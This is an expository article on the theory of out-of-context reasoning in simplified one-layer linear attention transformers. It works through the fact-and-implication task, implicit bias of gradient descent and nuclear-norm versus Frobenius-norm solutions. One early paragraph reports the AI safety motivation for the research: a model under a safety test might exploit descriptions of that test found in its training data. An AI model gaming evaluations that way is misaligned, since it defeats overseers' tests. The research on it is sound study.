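# Out-of-context reasoning in simplified transformers: what the theory shows

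## What out-of-context reasoning is, and the concepts the analysis needs

Out-of-context reasoning is a language model's ability to draw a conclusion from facts that appeared only in its training data, without writing out reasoning steps. Suppose a developer trains a model on three separate sentences: "Alice lives in Paris", "Alice speaks French" and "Raul lives in Paris". A user then asks which language Raul speaks, and the model answers "French". No training sentence gives Raul's language, and the question does not mention Paris. *Generalization or Hallucination?* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) introduces the ability with a similar example and explains mathematically how a very small model acquires it.

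Evans (2023), in the talk *Out of Context Reasoning in LLMs*, compared reasoning from premises in the prompt with reasoning from premises seen only in training. If the prompt contains "A implies B" and "A", the model can write out the step to B. If the two statements were instead separate training documents and the prompt only asks whether B is true, the model has to rely on what training left in its weights and answer at once. Evans described two ways this might work. The model might retrieve the stored premises one after another while it computes its answer, or training might already have combined them, so that a single retrieval is enough.

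The term comes from AI safety research. Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) defined the ability in *Taken out of context*, borrowing the phrase "out-of-context" from a paper published the same year by Krasheninnikov and colleagues. They worried that a model under a safety test might use descriptions of that test in its training data. In their experiments, some training documents said that a fictitious company, Latent AI, makes a chatbot named Pangolin, and others said that Pangolin answers in German. They asked the model how Latent AI's chatbot would reply to a question about the weather, and the correct reply was in German.

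Their definition requires a non-obvious link between the prompt and a training document, one that takes "sophisticated semantic understanding" to grasp. They did not define that phrase rigorously, so the definition is precise enough for experiments but not for proving a theorem. Huang and colleagues therefore work with triples of subject, relation and answer, such as (Raul, lives in, Paris), and with a rule that links one triple to another about the same subject. This covers inferring an implication from a fact but leaves out other inferences, such as reversing a statement.

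The other simplification is the size of the model. Experimenters can record every weight of a neural network throughout training, but Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, argue that networks are hard to understand because a great many weights influence one another in nonlinear ways. They suggest studying simpler models, as physicists study the harmonic oscillator and the hydrogen atom, which are simple enough to solve and supply intuition about much else. GPT-3, a large language model from 2020, is a transformer (the type of network behind nearly all such models) with 96 layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, began instead with transformers of two layers or fewer and kept only the attention blocks. Huang and colleagues use one layer with a single attention head, which is enough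 for out-of-context reasoning to appear. A mechanism found in such a small model may also exist in a large one, but researchers need to check for it there.

### The parts of one attention head

A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers. The simplest choice is a one-hot vector. If the vocabulary has 100 tokens, each vector has 100 entries, with a 1 in its token's position and 0 everywhere else. The question about Raul can consist of three tokens ("Raul", "speaks" and a marker that ends the question), and the model has to predict the fourth.

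An attention head moves information from one position in the text to another using four matrices, which are tables of numbers that turn one vector into another. The head multiplies the vector at the last position by the query matrix and the vector at each position by the key matrix. For each position, it then takes the dot product of the two results by multiplying matching entries and adding the products. This number determines the attention weight, or how much the token at that position counts. The value matrix turns each token's vector into the content that the head passes on. The head adds up these contents in proportion to their attention weights, and the output matrix converts the sum into the head's output.

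Elhage and colleagues observed that the four matrices affect the calculation only through two products. The product of the query and key matrices, called the key-query matrix, determines where the head attends. The product of the output and value matrices, called the output-value matrix or W_OV, determines what effect a token has once the head attends to it. With the attention weights held fixed, the scores for the next token are a weighted sum of contributions from the tokens in the prompt.

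With one-hot vectors this sum is easy to read. Multiplying a matrix by a one-hot vector picks out one column, so each column of W_OV belongs to a token in the prompt and each row to a possible answer. The entry in row "French" and column "Raul" is the score that "Raul" contributes to the answer "French". When the head gives the subject and the relation an attention weight of one each, the total is

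score of "French" = W_OV(French, Raul) + W_OV(French, speaks).

W_OV is in effect a table of associations, and training fills it in.

A standard transformer adds a step that this description skipped. It passes the dot products through a function named softmax, which makes the attention weights positive and makes them sum to one. Linear attention omits the softmax. Engineers had practical reasons for the change: *Transformers are RNNs* (2020) replaced softmax attention with a linear form to save computing time and memory. Theorists like it because the whole head collapses into a chain of matrix products. In the notation of Huang and colleagues, the model is

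f(X) = W_O W_Vᵀ Xᵀ X W_KQ x_T,

where the raised T stands for swapping a matrix's rows and columns. The formula reads most easily from the right. The vector x_T represents the last token, and W_KQ is the key-query matrix. X stacks the vectors of all the tokens in the prompt, one per row, so X W_KQ x_T is a list of attention weights, one for each token. Multiplying by Xᵀ adds up the token vectors in those proportions. The product W_O W_Vᵀ, which is W_OV, turns the result into scores for the answers.

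In *Linear attention is (maybe) all you need (to understand transformer optimization)*, Ahn, Yun and colleagues (2023) trained three-layer linear transformers to solve small regression problems. They found several oddities previously reported for full transformers, including the large advantage of Adam (an optimizer that adapts its step size to each weight) over plain stochastic gradient descent. They also noted that two softmax heads were needed to match one linear head on these problems, and that a head without softmax may spread its attention over more tokens. Because their comparison concerns how training proceeds on numerical regression, it only loosely supports using linear attention as a stand-in when the task is to recall facts.

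### From scores to a training signal

A model's logits are the raw scores it gives to possible answers. Suppose the logits for Raul's language are 2 for French, 1 for German and 0 for Japanese. Softmax turns them into probabilities by raising the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit, then dividing each result by the sum of the results. The powers are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, so French gets a probability of 0.67, German 0.24 and Japanese 0.09. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so logits of 102, 101 and 100 would give the same ones. The margin is the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of a wrong one. If French is correct, the margin is 1 against German and 2 against Japanese.

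Cross-entropy loss measures how badly the model did. For one question, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability of the correct answer, which gives a loss of 0.41 in this example. The training loss is the average over all training examples. A probability of one would give a loss of zero, but softmax never quite reaches one. Doubling every entry of W_OV while the attention weights stay fixed changes the logits to 4, 2 and 0, which raises the probability of French to 0.87 and lowers the loss to 0.14. Once a model ranks the correct answer first on every training example, scaling up its weights always reduces the loss, so training never reaches a final set of weights. It is more useful to track the weights' proportions to one another, which mathematicians call the direction of the weights.

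Training works by gradient descent. The gradient lists, for every weight, how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. At each step the training program subtracts a small multiple of the gradient from the weights, and the loss goes down a little. Gradient flow is the limit of this process as the steps become infinitely small. The weights then follow a smooth curve, and their rate of change at each moment is the negative of the gradient, dθ/dt = −∇L(θ), where θ stands for all the weights and L for the loss. Theorists often prove results for gradient flow because it is easier to analyse, as *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (Vardi, 2022) explains. Real training takes finite steps on random batches of data, and both have effects that gradient flow leaves out. Large steps, for example, prevent training from settling in narrow valleys of the loss.

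### Rank, the Frobenius norm and the nuclear norm

W_OV is a matrix, so comparing two possible results of training means comparing matrices, and there is more than one way to measure the size of a matrix. A 2-by-2 example shows how these measures can differ.

Such a matrix sends each point of the plane to another point. It turns a circle of radius one around the origin into an ellipse, and the half-lengths of the ellipse's two axes are the matrix's singular values. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, 1) sends (1, 1) to (2, 2), twice as far from the origin, and (1, −1) to (0, 0). The ellipse collapses into a line segment, and the singular values are 2 and 0. The rank of a matrix is the number of its nonzero singular values, so this matrix has rank one. We can also see this from the rows, because the second repeats the first.

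The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, here the square root of 4, which is 2. The nuclear norm is the sum of the singular values, here 2 + 0 = 2. The two agree in this case, but they part ways as soon as the bottom-right entry changes while the other three entries stay at 1:

| Bottom-right entry | Singular values | Rank | Frobenius norm | Nuclear norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
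| −1 | 1.41 and 1.41 | 2 | 2.00 | 2.83 |
| 0 | 1.62 and 0.62 | 2 | 1.73 | 2.24 |
| 1 | 2.00 and 0.00 | 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 2.62 and 0.38 | 2 | 2.65 | 3.00 |

Now suppose the bottom-right entry is missing. The Frobenius norm is smallest if we fill in 0, because each entry adds to that norm separately and a zero adds nothing. The nuclear norm is smallest if we fill in 1, which makes the second row a copy of the first.

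*Guaranteed Minimum-Rank Solutions of Linear Matrix Equations via Nuclear Norm Minimization* (Recht, Fazel and Parrilo, 2007) studies this kind of gap-filling, known as matrix completion, on a larger scale. Often the aim is to find the lowest-rank matrix that agrees with the known entries, but in general this is computationally intractable. Minimizing the nuclear norm is a tractable substitute because the norm is convex, so a search cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is not the global one. For a matrix of rank r, the nuclear norm is at least the Frobenius norm and at most √r times it. The two norms are therefore equal at rank one, so among matrices with the same Frobenius norm, those of rank one have the smallest nuclear norm. For example, the matrices in the table's rows for −1 and 1 both have a Frobenius norm of 2, but their nuclear norms are 2.83 and 2 respectively.

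Minimizing the nuclear norm does not always find the lowest-rank matrix. If we know only the two diagonal entries of a two-by-two matrix, and both are 1, filling the gaps with ones gives rank one and filling them with zeros gives rank two, but the nuclear norm is 2 either way. Recht and colleagues prove that minimizing the nuclear norm recovers the lowest-rank matrix when the known data meet a certain condition. Several kinds of random measurement very probably meet this condition if there are enough measurements. If too few entries are known, they do not reveal the repeated pattern.

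### Implicit bias

Minimizing a norm to fill a gap is a deliberate choice, but gradient descent can favor one solution in a similar way even when no one has specified a preference. For example, a model might have two weights and a single training example, which requires that w₁ + 2w₂ = 5. Infinitely many pairs satisfy this equation, including (5, 0), (3, 1), (1, 2) and (0, 2.5), and each has a squared-error loss of zero.

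Gradient descent still ends at one of them. The gradient is always a multiple of (1, 2), the coefficients in the equation, so weights that start at (0, 0) can move only along the line through (0, 0) and (1, 2), and they stop at (1, 2). This solution has the smallest Euclidean norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights) of all the solutions. *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) proves the same for any number of independent equations with more unknowns than equations, provided that the step size is small enough. If the weights in the example start at (4, 0) instead, they end at (4.2, 0.4). In general, as Vardi notes, gradient flow on a linear regression problem ends at the solution nearest to where it began.

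The preference for small weights comes from the training method, not from a term in the loss. Theorists call this implicit bias, the tendency of a training method to pick one kind of solution among many that fit the data equally well. Modern networks usually have more weights than training examples, and *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks* (2026) notes that many of them can fit even random labels perfectly. A perfect fit is therefore weak evidence of how a network will answer a question that was not in its training data. For example, a model that answers "French" when asked for Raul's language can have the same training loss as a model that guesses.

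The bias also depends on how the model is written. In the example above, we can replace w₁ with u₁² − v₁² and w₂ with u₂² − v₂², and train the u's and v's instead. The new model can express exactly the same pairs (w₁, w₂) as the old one. If all four new weights start at the same value, w₁ and w₂ still start at zero. Vardi reports that when that value is tiny, gradient flow approaches the solution with the smallest sum of absolute values. Here that is (0, 2.5), whose sum is 2.5, compared with 3 for (1, 2). If the starting value is very large, gradient flow approaches (1, 2), as it did in the original model. Changing the optimizer can have a comparable effect, and *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) gives Adam as an example.

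In these cases one can state exactly which quantity training keeps small, but for many networks nobody can. Vardi cites a proof that even for a single neuron with the common ReLU activation, which replaces negative outputs with zero, no informative function of the weights is such a quantity. Linear models are easier to analyze, but still not trivial. *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks* set out only in 2026 to extend the analysis from gradient flow to gradient descent with finite steps for networks of more than two layers.

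## The fact-and-implication task and two versions of a one-layer transformer

Testing which solution gradient descent picks requires a task whose training data leave some answers open. Huang and colleagues adapted theirs from *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (Nichani, Lee and Bietti, 2024), which proves that a single layer can store a number of facts roughly proportional to its number of weights. In the original task, the model sees a subject token and a relation token, such as a country and "capital", among meaningless noise tokens and must give the matching answer. It can do this by memorizing every triple of subject, relation and answer. Huang and colleagues removed the noise tokens and withheld some of the triples from training, so memorizing is no longer enough.

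### Four blocks of data

The task has a set of subjects, two relations r₁ and r₂, n facts b₁, …, bₙ and n implications c₁, …, cₙ. We can read r₁ as "lives in", r₂ as "speaks", the facts as cities and the implications as languages. Each fact belongs with exactly one implication, and the rule that links them holds for every subject s:

(s, r₁, bᵢ) implies (s, r₂, cᵢ).

Several subjects share each pair of fact and implication. Of these, m_train are training subjects, whose fact and implication both appear in the training data, and m_test are test subjects, whose fact appears alone. Both numbers are the same for every pair. A small case has two cities and four people, with m_train = m_test = 1:

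| Subject | lives in | speaks |
|---|---|---|
| Alice (training subject) | Paris | French |
| Mei (training subject) | Tokyo | Japanese |
| Raul (test subject) | Paris | French (held out) |
| Omar (test subject) | Tokyo | Japanese (held out) |

The data consist of four blocks: facts about training subjects, implications about training subjects, facts about test subjects, and implications about test subjects. The model trains on the first three blocks, which here contain six triples in total, and is tested on the last, the languages of Raul and Omar.

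Each triple becomes a sequence of four tokens, with the answer last. A training sequence therefore contains a city or a language but never both, so Paris and French are connected only through Alice, who appears with each. The model starts with no knowledge of the world, so the names are only labels. Swapping "French" and "Japanese" throughout the data would leave the task exactly as hard and make "Japanese" the correct answer for Raul.

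Softmax spreads the probability over all 2n answers, both cities and languages. When the question asks for a language, the model can therefore err by naming a city or by naming the wrong language.

### One head, two sets of weights

Huang and colleagues compare two versions of the linear attention head:

factorized model: f(X) = W_O W_Vᵀ Xᵀ X W_KQ x_T

non-factorized model: f(X) = W_OV Xᵀ X W_KQ x_T

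The factorized model trains the output matrix W_O and the value matrix W_V separately. Both have d rows and d_h columns, where d is the length of a token's vector and d_h is the head's inner dimension. The non-factorized model replaces their product with a single d-by-d matrix and trains that directly. If the attention weights stay fixed, the non-factorized model's scores are linear in the entries of this matrix, whereas the factorized model's scores depend on products of entries of W_O and W_V. *Feature Resemblance* (2026), a later study of analogical reasoning, therefore calls the non-factorized model linear and the factorized model bilinear.

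Ordinary transformers keep the output and value matrices separate. Theorists often merge them because this simplifies the formulas and the head can still compute the same things. Both versions here merge the key and query matrices into W_KQ, so the comparison isolates the effect of merging the output and value matrices.

With one-hot vectors, the score of an answer a is the sum of three terms, one each for the subject, the relation and the marker that ends the question.

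For their first theorems, Huang and colleagues give the subject and the relation the same fixed attention weight and leave out the end marker, which appears in every prompt and so cannot distinguish one question from another. With attention weights of one, the logit is

f((s, r), a) = W_OV(a, s) + W_OV(a, r).

The following choice of W_OV solves the task with four people. Only the rows for answers and the columns for subjects and relations matter:

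| Answer | Alice | Mei | Raul | Omar | lives in | speaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Tokyo | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| French | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Japanese | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

To find Raul's language, we add the columns "Raul" and "speaks". The "speaks" column raises the scores of both languages and lowers those of both cities, while the "Raul" column raises Paris and French and lowers Tokyo and Japanese. The relation therefore determines the kind of answer, and the subject determines which pair it comes from. French is the only answer that both columns raise, so it scores highest, at 2. Paris and Japanese score 0, and Tokyo scores −2.

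This works because no city is also a language. Nichani and colleagues likewise assume that different relations have separate sets of answers. Suppose instead that the relations were "born in" and "lives in", and that everyone born in Paris lived in Tokyo and everyone born in Tokyo lived in Paris. Changing the relation from "born in" to "lives in" would have to switch the higher score from Paris to Tokyo for some subjects and from Tokyo to Paris for others. But it changes each city's score by an amount that doesn't depend on the subject, so no choice of W_OV could answer all the questions.

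The head also doesn't look up Raul's city to find Raul's language. The score for French is already in Raul's column, so one lookup is enough. This corresponds to the second of Evans's two mechanisms, in which training combines the premises before anyone asks the question. Transformers generally need at least two layers of attention to follow a chain of two facts, and Huang and colleagues describe their one-layer model's method as a shortcut around that limit.

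The training data doesn't require the shortcut, however. Suppose we set the four entries in the rows "French" and "Japanese" and the columns "Raul" and "Omar" to zero. For the question of where Raul lives, Paris still scores 2, Tokyo 0 and each language −1. The other five training questions also keep their correct answers. But for the question of which language Raul speaks, French and Japanese now score 1 each, so the model narrows the answer to a language but doesn't favor the correct one.

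Both matrices rank the correct answer first on every training question, so scaling up either one brings the training loss arbitrarily close to zero. The outcome depends on which matrix training produces.

### Both models can express the same functions

Huang and colleagues show that when the inner dimension d_h is at least d, the two models can represent the same matrices, so any difference between the models must have another cause. Because both formulas depend on the output and value weights only through their product, it is enough to show that each model can produce any product that the other can.

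Going from the factorized model to the non-factorized one is immediate: set W_OV equal to W_O W_Vᵀ. For the other direction, take any W_OV and write it as

W_OV = U Σ Vᵀ.

This is the singular value decomposition, which exists for every matrix. If W_OV has rank r, then Σ is an r-by-r diagonal matrix containing the nonzero singular values, and the columns of U and V are perpendicular vectors of length one. Now let Σ^½ contain the square roots of the singular values and set

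W_O = U Σ^½ and W_V = V Σ^½.

Multiplying these gives W_O W_Vᵀ = U Σ^½ Σ^½ Vᵀ = W_OV. Each matrix has r columns, and if d_h is larger than r, the remaining columns can be filled with zeros. W_OV is d × d, so its rank r is at most d, and d_h columns are always enough. The two models then give identical logits on every prompt, so their training and test losses are also identical.

The proof also shows how much room a particular matrix needs, namely an inner dimension at least as large as its rank. The matrix in the table above has rank two, so two numbers per token are enough. One way to split it is to assign these vectors:

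| Tokens | Vector |
|---|---|
| Alice, Raul | (1, 0) |
| Mei, Omar | (−1, 0) |
| lives in | (0, 1) |
| speaks | (0, −1) |
| Paris | (1, 1) |
| Tokyo | (−1, 1) |
| French | (1, −1) |
| Japanese | (−1, −1) |

The vectors of the subjects and relations are rows of W_V, and those of the answers are rows of W_O. Each entry of W_OV is the dot product of an answer's vector with the vector of a subject or relation. For example, the entry for French and Raul is 1 × 1 + (−1) × 0 = 1. The question about Raul's language corresponds to the sum of the vectors for "Raul" and "speaks", which is (1, −1), the same as the vector for French. The version of the matrix with four zeros has rank three, so two numbers per token are not enough to represent it.

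### What the two models learned

Huang and colleagues then trained both models on a larger version of the task, with 80 subjects and 20 pairs of fact and implication. Four subjects shared each pair, and only one of the four was a training subject. The training data therefore contained 80 facts and 20 implications, and the test used the other 60 implications. The researchers represented the 123 tokens in the vocabulary as one-hot vectors with 128 entries. They also set the inner dimension to 128, which is large enough for the two models to be equally expressive. They trained for 20,000 steps with AdamW, a variant of Adam, whereas their theorems cover plain gradient descent.

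Both models reached a training loss of zero, to within measurement precision, but only the factorized model also reached a test loss of zero. It inferred the implications of three unseen subjects per pair from a single training subject, the smallest number that could reveal the pairing. The non-factorized model did not generalize. For comparison, a model that spread all its probability evenly over the 20 implications would have a test loss of ln 20, or about 3.0.

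Since the two models can express the same functions, the difference must come from how training changes their weights; gradient descent implicitly keeps a different norm of W_OV small in each case. Huang and colleagues point out that most earlier theoretical work on how transformers learn merges the output and value matrices because this leaves expressivity unchanged. In this experiment, however, merging them removed the model's ability to reason out of context.

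The two models differ in their learned weights. The part of W_OV that affects the answers has 40 rows, for 20 facts and 20 implications, and 82 columns, for 80 subjects and two relations. Apart from the two relation columns, it divides into four blocks matching the four blocks of data. In the non-factorized model, the block for the implications of test subjects contained only zeros, as in the altered matrix for Raul and Omar. In the factorized model, this block resembled the one for training subjects, although no training example paired a test subject with its implication.

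In the non-factorized model, the scores for "Paris" and "French" given "Raul" are two separate weights, so a training example that raises one does not directly change the other. In the factorized model, both scores depend on the same vector for Raul. Training on the fact that Raul lives in Paris moves that vector toward the vector for Paris. If Alice's examples have already made the vectors for Paris and French point in partly the same direction, Raul's score for French rises too.

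Huang and colleagues drew this arrangement for a case with three pairs and 12 subjects, nine of them training subjects. They used CVXPY, a program for convex optimization, to compute the matrix that their theory identifies as the solution for the factorized model, and then split it into vectors by singular value decomposition. The picture therefore illustrates the theory and does not show vectors from a trained network, although the pattern of weights was consistent with that of the network they had trained on the larger task.

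Three numbers per token were enough for this matrix. The vectors of all the subjects lie in one plane, where the three pairs point in directions 120 degrees apart and a test subject points the same way as the training subjects of the same pair. The two relation vectors are perpendicular to the plane, one pointing up and the other down. Adding a relation to a subject therefore moves the subject's vector above or below the plane, toward the fact or the implication. The sum is close to the vector of the correct answer, though the match is not exact, unlike in the example with four people. The cosine similarity between the two is above 0.9, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction and 0 means that they are perpendicular.

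### How small the inner dimension can be

In ordinary transformers, the inner dimension of a head is usually much smaller than the length of a token's vector. Huang and colleagues tested whether the factorized model needs a large inner dimension by training it with values of 3, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 128. They kept the 80 subjects and 20 pairs but made the split easier, with three training subjects and one test subject per pair. An inner dimension of 4 was enough for the model to infer the unseen implications. At that size, W_O and W_V together have 1,024 weights, compared with 32,768 at an inner dimension of 128.

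Four numbers per token can keep 20 pairs apart because the directions for different pairs do not have to be perpendicular. Even three numbers can in principle give every question its correct answer, since 20 directions fit around a circle at intervals of 18 degrees and a third dimension can separate facts from implications. But neighboring directions on the circle are very similar. If all the vectors in the plane have length one, a subject's dot product is 1 with the correct city and 0.95 with the nearest wrong one, so the weights must grow very large before the model gives the correct city a high probability. A fourth number lets the directions spread farther apart, over a sphere. This may be why the smallest size at which Huang and colleagues report success is 4 and not 3.

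The proof does not cover this success. The theorem that describes where training leads the factorized model assumes that the inner dimension is at least the rank of the optimal W_OV. With 20 pairs and more training subjects than test subjects, that rank is 20. The theorem therefore applies to the runs with inner dimensions of 32 and 128, but not to the four with smaller dimensions.

Factorized models with a small inner dimension may generalize partly because they cannot represent the solution that memorizes. A head with an inner dimension of 4 can only represent matrices of rank 4 or less, and the matrix that theory predicts for the non-factorized model, with zeros for the implications of test subjects, has rank 39 in this task. With an inner dimension of 128, the factorized model can represent both this matrix and the one that generalizes, so that run is better evidence that training itself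 favors the one that generalizes.

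## How gradient descent selects among solutions that fit the data equally well

In the task with four people, the training loss alone does not determine whether training approaches the matrix that gives Raul's language or the one that leaves it undetermined. To predict which, we need to know how the ratios between the weights change as the weights grow.

Data are linearly separable if some linear model ranks the correct answer first on every training example. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry et al.) gives a short proof that training on such data never reaches final weights. If weights w* separate the data, then moving any other weights a little in the direction of w* raises every margin and lowers the loss, so the gradient is never zero. Yet gradient descent with small enough steps drives the gradient toward zero. This is possible only if the weights grow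 without limit, in which case the margins also grow without limit and the loss approaches zero.

The direction of the weights does settle, as a small example shows. The earlier regression example required w₁ + 2w₂ = 5. Suppose that a model now only has to make w₁ + 2w₂ positive, and that its loss is e^−(w₁ + 2w₂), which closely matches cross-entropy once the margin is large. The gradient is still a multiple of (1, 2). If the weights start at (4, 0), gradient flow gives w₁ + 2w₂ = ln(5t + e⁴) at time t:

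| Time | w₁ | w₂ | w₂ / w₁ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| One thousand | 4.91 | 1.81 | 0.37 | 2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| One million | 6.28 | 4.57 | 0.73 | 2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| One trillion | 9.05 | 10.10 | 1.12 | 2 × 10⁻¹³ |

The ratio in the fourth column approaches 2 from any starting point, because the growing multiple of (1, 2) eventually outweighs the initial weights. In the regression example, by contrast, the final weights depended on the initial weights. *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (2018) emphasizes this difference between losses with and without a finite minimum.

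The ratio changes very slowly, however. Soudry and colleagues prove that for almost all separable datasets, the loss after t steps falls roughly as 1/t, while the distance between the weights' direction and its limit shrinks only as 1/log t. They also trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small labeled images. Between the 400th and the 4,000th pass through the data, the training loss fell from 0.002 to 0.00003 and the error rate on validation images fell from 9.1% to 8.9%. But the validation loss rose from 0.77 to 1.18, because larger weights made the network more confident in its remaining mistakes.

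### The maximum-margin direction

With one training example, the direction of the weights converges to that of the example. With several, the examples with the smallest margins, called support vectors, determine the limiting direction. Suppose the model must give positive scores to both (1, 2) and (3, 2), and its weights are g times (0.2, 0.4). The margins are then g and 1.4g, and the gradient scales the two examples by e^−g and e^−1.4g. The first factor is about 55 times the second when g is 10, and about 3,000 times the second when g is 20. Late in training, examples that aren't support vectors therefore have no noticeable effect on the weights.

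The weights approach the direction that makes the smallest margin as large as possible for weights of a given length. This is also the direction of the shortest weights whose margins are all at least 1. If weights of length 1 have a smallest margin of 0.5, doubling them raises that margin to 1 and their length to 2. A direction with a larger margin needs less lengthening. A support vector machine (SVM), an older type of classifier, finds these shortest weights.

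For two possible answers, Soudry and colleagues prove that

w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t),

where ŵ minimizes ‖w‖² subject to wᵀxₙ ≥ 1 for every training example xₙ. (They flip the sign of examples with a negative label, so that a positive score is always correct.) The remainder ρ(t) grows at most as fast as log log t, so the first term dominates and w(t)/‖w(t)‖ approaches ŵ/‖ŵ‖. With more than two answers, each answer has its own weights, and the correct answer's score must exceed every other score by at least 1. For this case they prove the result for "almost all" datasets, which excludes only sets that have probability zero under random sampling from a continuous distribution. The one-hot vectors of the fact-and-implication task are not such a sample, so the task needs a theorem without this exception.

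A large margin alone also does not explain out-of-context reasoning. Vardi notes that standard bounds link large margins to good generalization, but those bounds concern new examples from the same distribution as the training data. The training data here contain no question about a test subject's implication. Both versions of the attention head also maximize a margin, but under different measures of the weights' length.

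### Models that multiply weights together

The factorized model's scores depend on products of weights, so the theorem for linear models does not apply. *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Lyu and Li, 2019) covers a broader class, homogeneous models. A model is homogeneous of order L if multiplying all its weights by a positive number c multiplies its scores by c^L. With fixed attention weights, the non-factorized model has order 1. The factorized model has order 2, since doubling both W_O and W_V quadruples every score.

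To compare weights of different lengths, Lyu and Li divide the smallest margin by ‖θ‖^L, where θ stands for all the weights. They prove that a smoothed version of this normalized margin never decreases once the training loss is low enough. Their proof splits the movement of the weights into a part that lengthens them and a part that turns them. Any turning raises the smoothed margin by an amount that depends on the square of its speed. Because the margin has an upper limit, the weights cannot keep turning quickly as they grow, and at moments when they hardly turn, their direction comes close to satisfying the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions for the problem

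minimize ½‖θ‖² subject to every margin being at least 1.

The KKT conditions extend the familiar rule that the slope is zero at a minimum to problems with constraints. Here they require that θ satisfy all the constraints and that

θ = Σ αₙ ∇hₙ(θ),

where hₙ is the n-th margin, the numbers αₙ are not negative, and αₙ is zero unless hₙ is exactly 1. To first order, no small change to the weights can then shorten them without breaking a constraint. If the problem is convex, every such KKT point is a global minimum. Otherwise it may be only a local minimum, or not even that.

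Lyu and Li show that every limit point of the weights' direction is the direction of a KKT point. A limit point here is a direction that the weights approach arbitrarily closely at later and later times. The result holds for gradient flow and, if the model is smooth, for gradient descent with suitably small steps. It covers cross-entropy with any number of answers and has no exception for unusual datasets.

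Their condition for a low enough loss is that the cross-entropy summed over all training examples falls below ln 2, or about 0.69, which gives every correct answer a probability above one half. Huang and colleagues assume only that the average loss falls below 1 at some time. This is too weak, because a model that narrows each question to two equally likely answers has an average loss of 0.69 but does not rank the correct answer first. The difference matters little in practice, since Huang and colleagues' models reached a training loss of almost zero.

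### Two ways to measure the same matrix

Huang and colleagues' first theorem applies these results to the two attention heads with fixed attention weights. Each pair of a training question and a wrong answer adds one constraint, which requires the margin h to be at least 1. The task with four people has six training questions with three wrong answers each, so it has 18 constraints.

In the non-factorized model, the weights are the entries of W_OV, and their Euclidean length is the Frobenius norm. Training therefore leads to KKT points of the problem

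minimize ½‖W_OV‖_F² subject to h ≥ 1 for every constraint.

The margins are linear in W_OV and the squared norm is strictly convex, so any KKT point is the unique global minimum. All limit points therefore coincide, and the direction of the weights converges. Huang and colleagues make convergence depend on a conjecture about data with more than two classes, but the conjecture isn't needed because the minimum is unique.

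The factorized model has two sets of weights, and the squared length of all its weights together is the sum of two squared Frobenius norms. The problem becomes

minimize ½(‖W_O‖_F² + ‖W_V‖_F²) subject to h ≥ 1 for every constraint,

where the margins are those of the product W_O W_Vᵀ. Many pairs of factors have the same product, and therefore the same margins, so a solution must use the cheapest pair. The cost of that pair is the nuclear norm of the product. For any matrix W,

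‖W‖_* = min ½(‖A‖_F² + ‖B‖_F²) over all A and B with ABᵀ = W.

The proof has two steps and uses the singular value decomposition W = UΣVᵀ. The first step shows that no pair costs less than the nuclear norm. Let Z = UVᵀ, and write ⟨X, Y⟩ for the sum of the products of the matching entries of X and Y. Then ⟨Z, W⟩ is the sum of the singular values, which is ‖W‖_*. Since W = ABᵀ, we can rearrange the same sum:

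‖W‖_* = ⟨Z, ABᵀ⟩ = ⟨ZB, A⟩ ≤ ‖ZB‖_F ‖A‖_F ≤ ‖B‖_F ‖A‖_F ≤ ½(‖A‖_F² + ‖B‖_F²).

The first inequality is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The second holds because no singular value of Z exceeds 1, so multiplying by Z cannot lengthen a vector. The third holds because (‖A‖_F − ‖B‖_F)² cannot be negative.

The second step shows that the pair A = UΣ^½ and B = VΣ^½ attains exactly this value. This is the same split that showed the two models to be equally expressive. The columns of U and V have length one, so ‖A‖_F² and ‖B‖_F² each equal the sum of the singular values, and half their total is ‖W‖_*. A and B each have as many columns as the rank of W, which is why the theorem includes a condition on the inner dimension.

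The vectors given earlier for the task with four people illustrate the identity. The six subject and relation vectors have length 1, and the four answer vectors have length √2, so half the sum of their squared lengths is ½(6 + 8) = 7. The nuclear norm of the product is slightly lower, at 6.83. We reach it by multiplying the second coordinate of the relation vectors by 1.19 and dividing the second coordinate of the answer vectors by the same number, which balances the two factors without changing their product.

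Huang and colleagues prove this form of the identity in their appendix. In their main text, they square the nuclear norm on the left side, which cannot be right, because multiplying W by 4 would then multiply the left side by 16 and the right side by 4. The error does not affect the theorem, since the matrix with the smallest nuclear norm also has the smallest squared nuclear norm.

The identity also explains why the nuclear norm was smallest with a repeated row in the earlier two-by-two example. Suppose two answers and two subjects each have a vector, and three of the four dot products between an answer and a subject must equal 1. The sum of the vectors' squared lengths is smallest when all four are the same vector of length 1, which makes the fourth dot product 1 as well.

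We can now compare the two matrices for the task with four people. If we halve both, their smallest training margin is exactly 1:

| Matrix | Frobenius norm | Nuclear norm |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the languages of Raul and Omar | 2.45 | 3.41 |
| Has zeros for their languages | 2.24 | 3.65 |

The matrix with zeros has the smaller Frobenius norm, while the one that generalizes has the smaller nuclear norm. Neither matrix is necessarily the best possible one, but comparing them shows how the same training data can lead the two models to different answers.

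According to Soudry and colleagues, *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* had already connected gradient descent on a factorized matrix, with an exponential loss, to the largest margin for a given nuclear norm. That result needed additional assumptions about how the directions of the weights and gradients converge.

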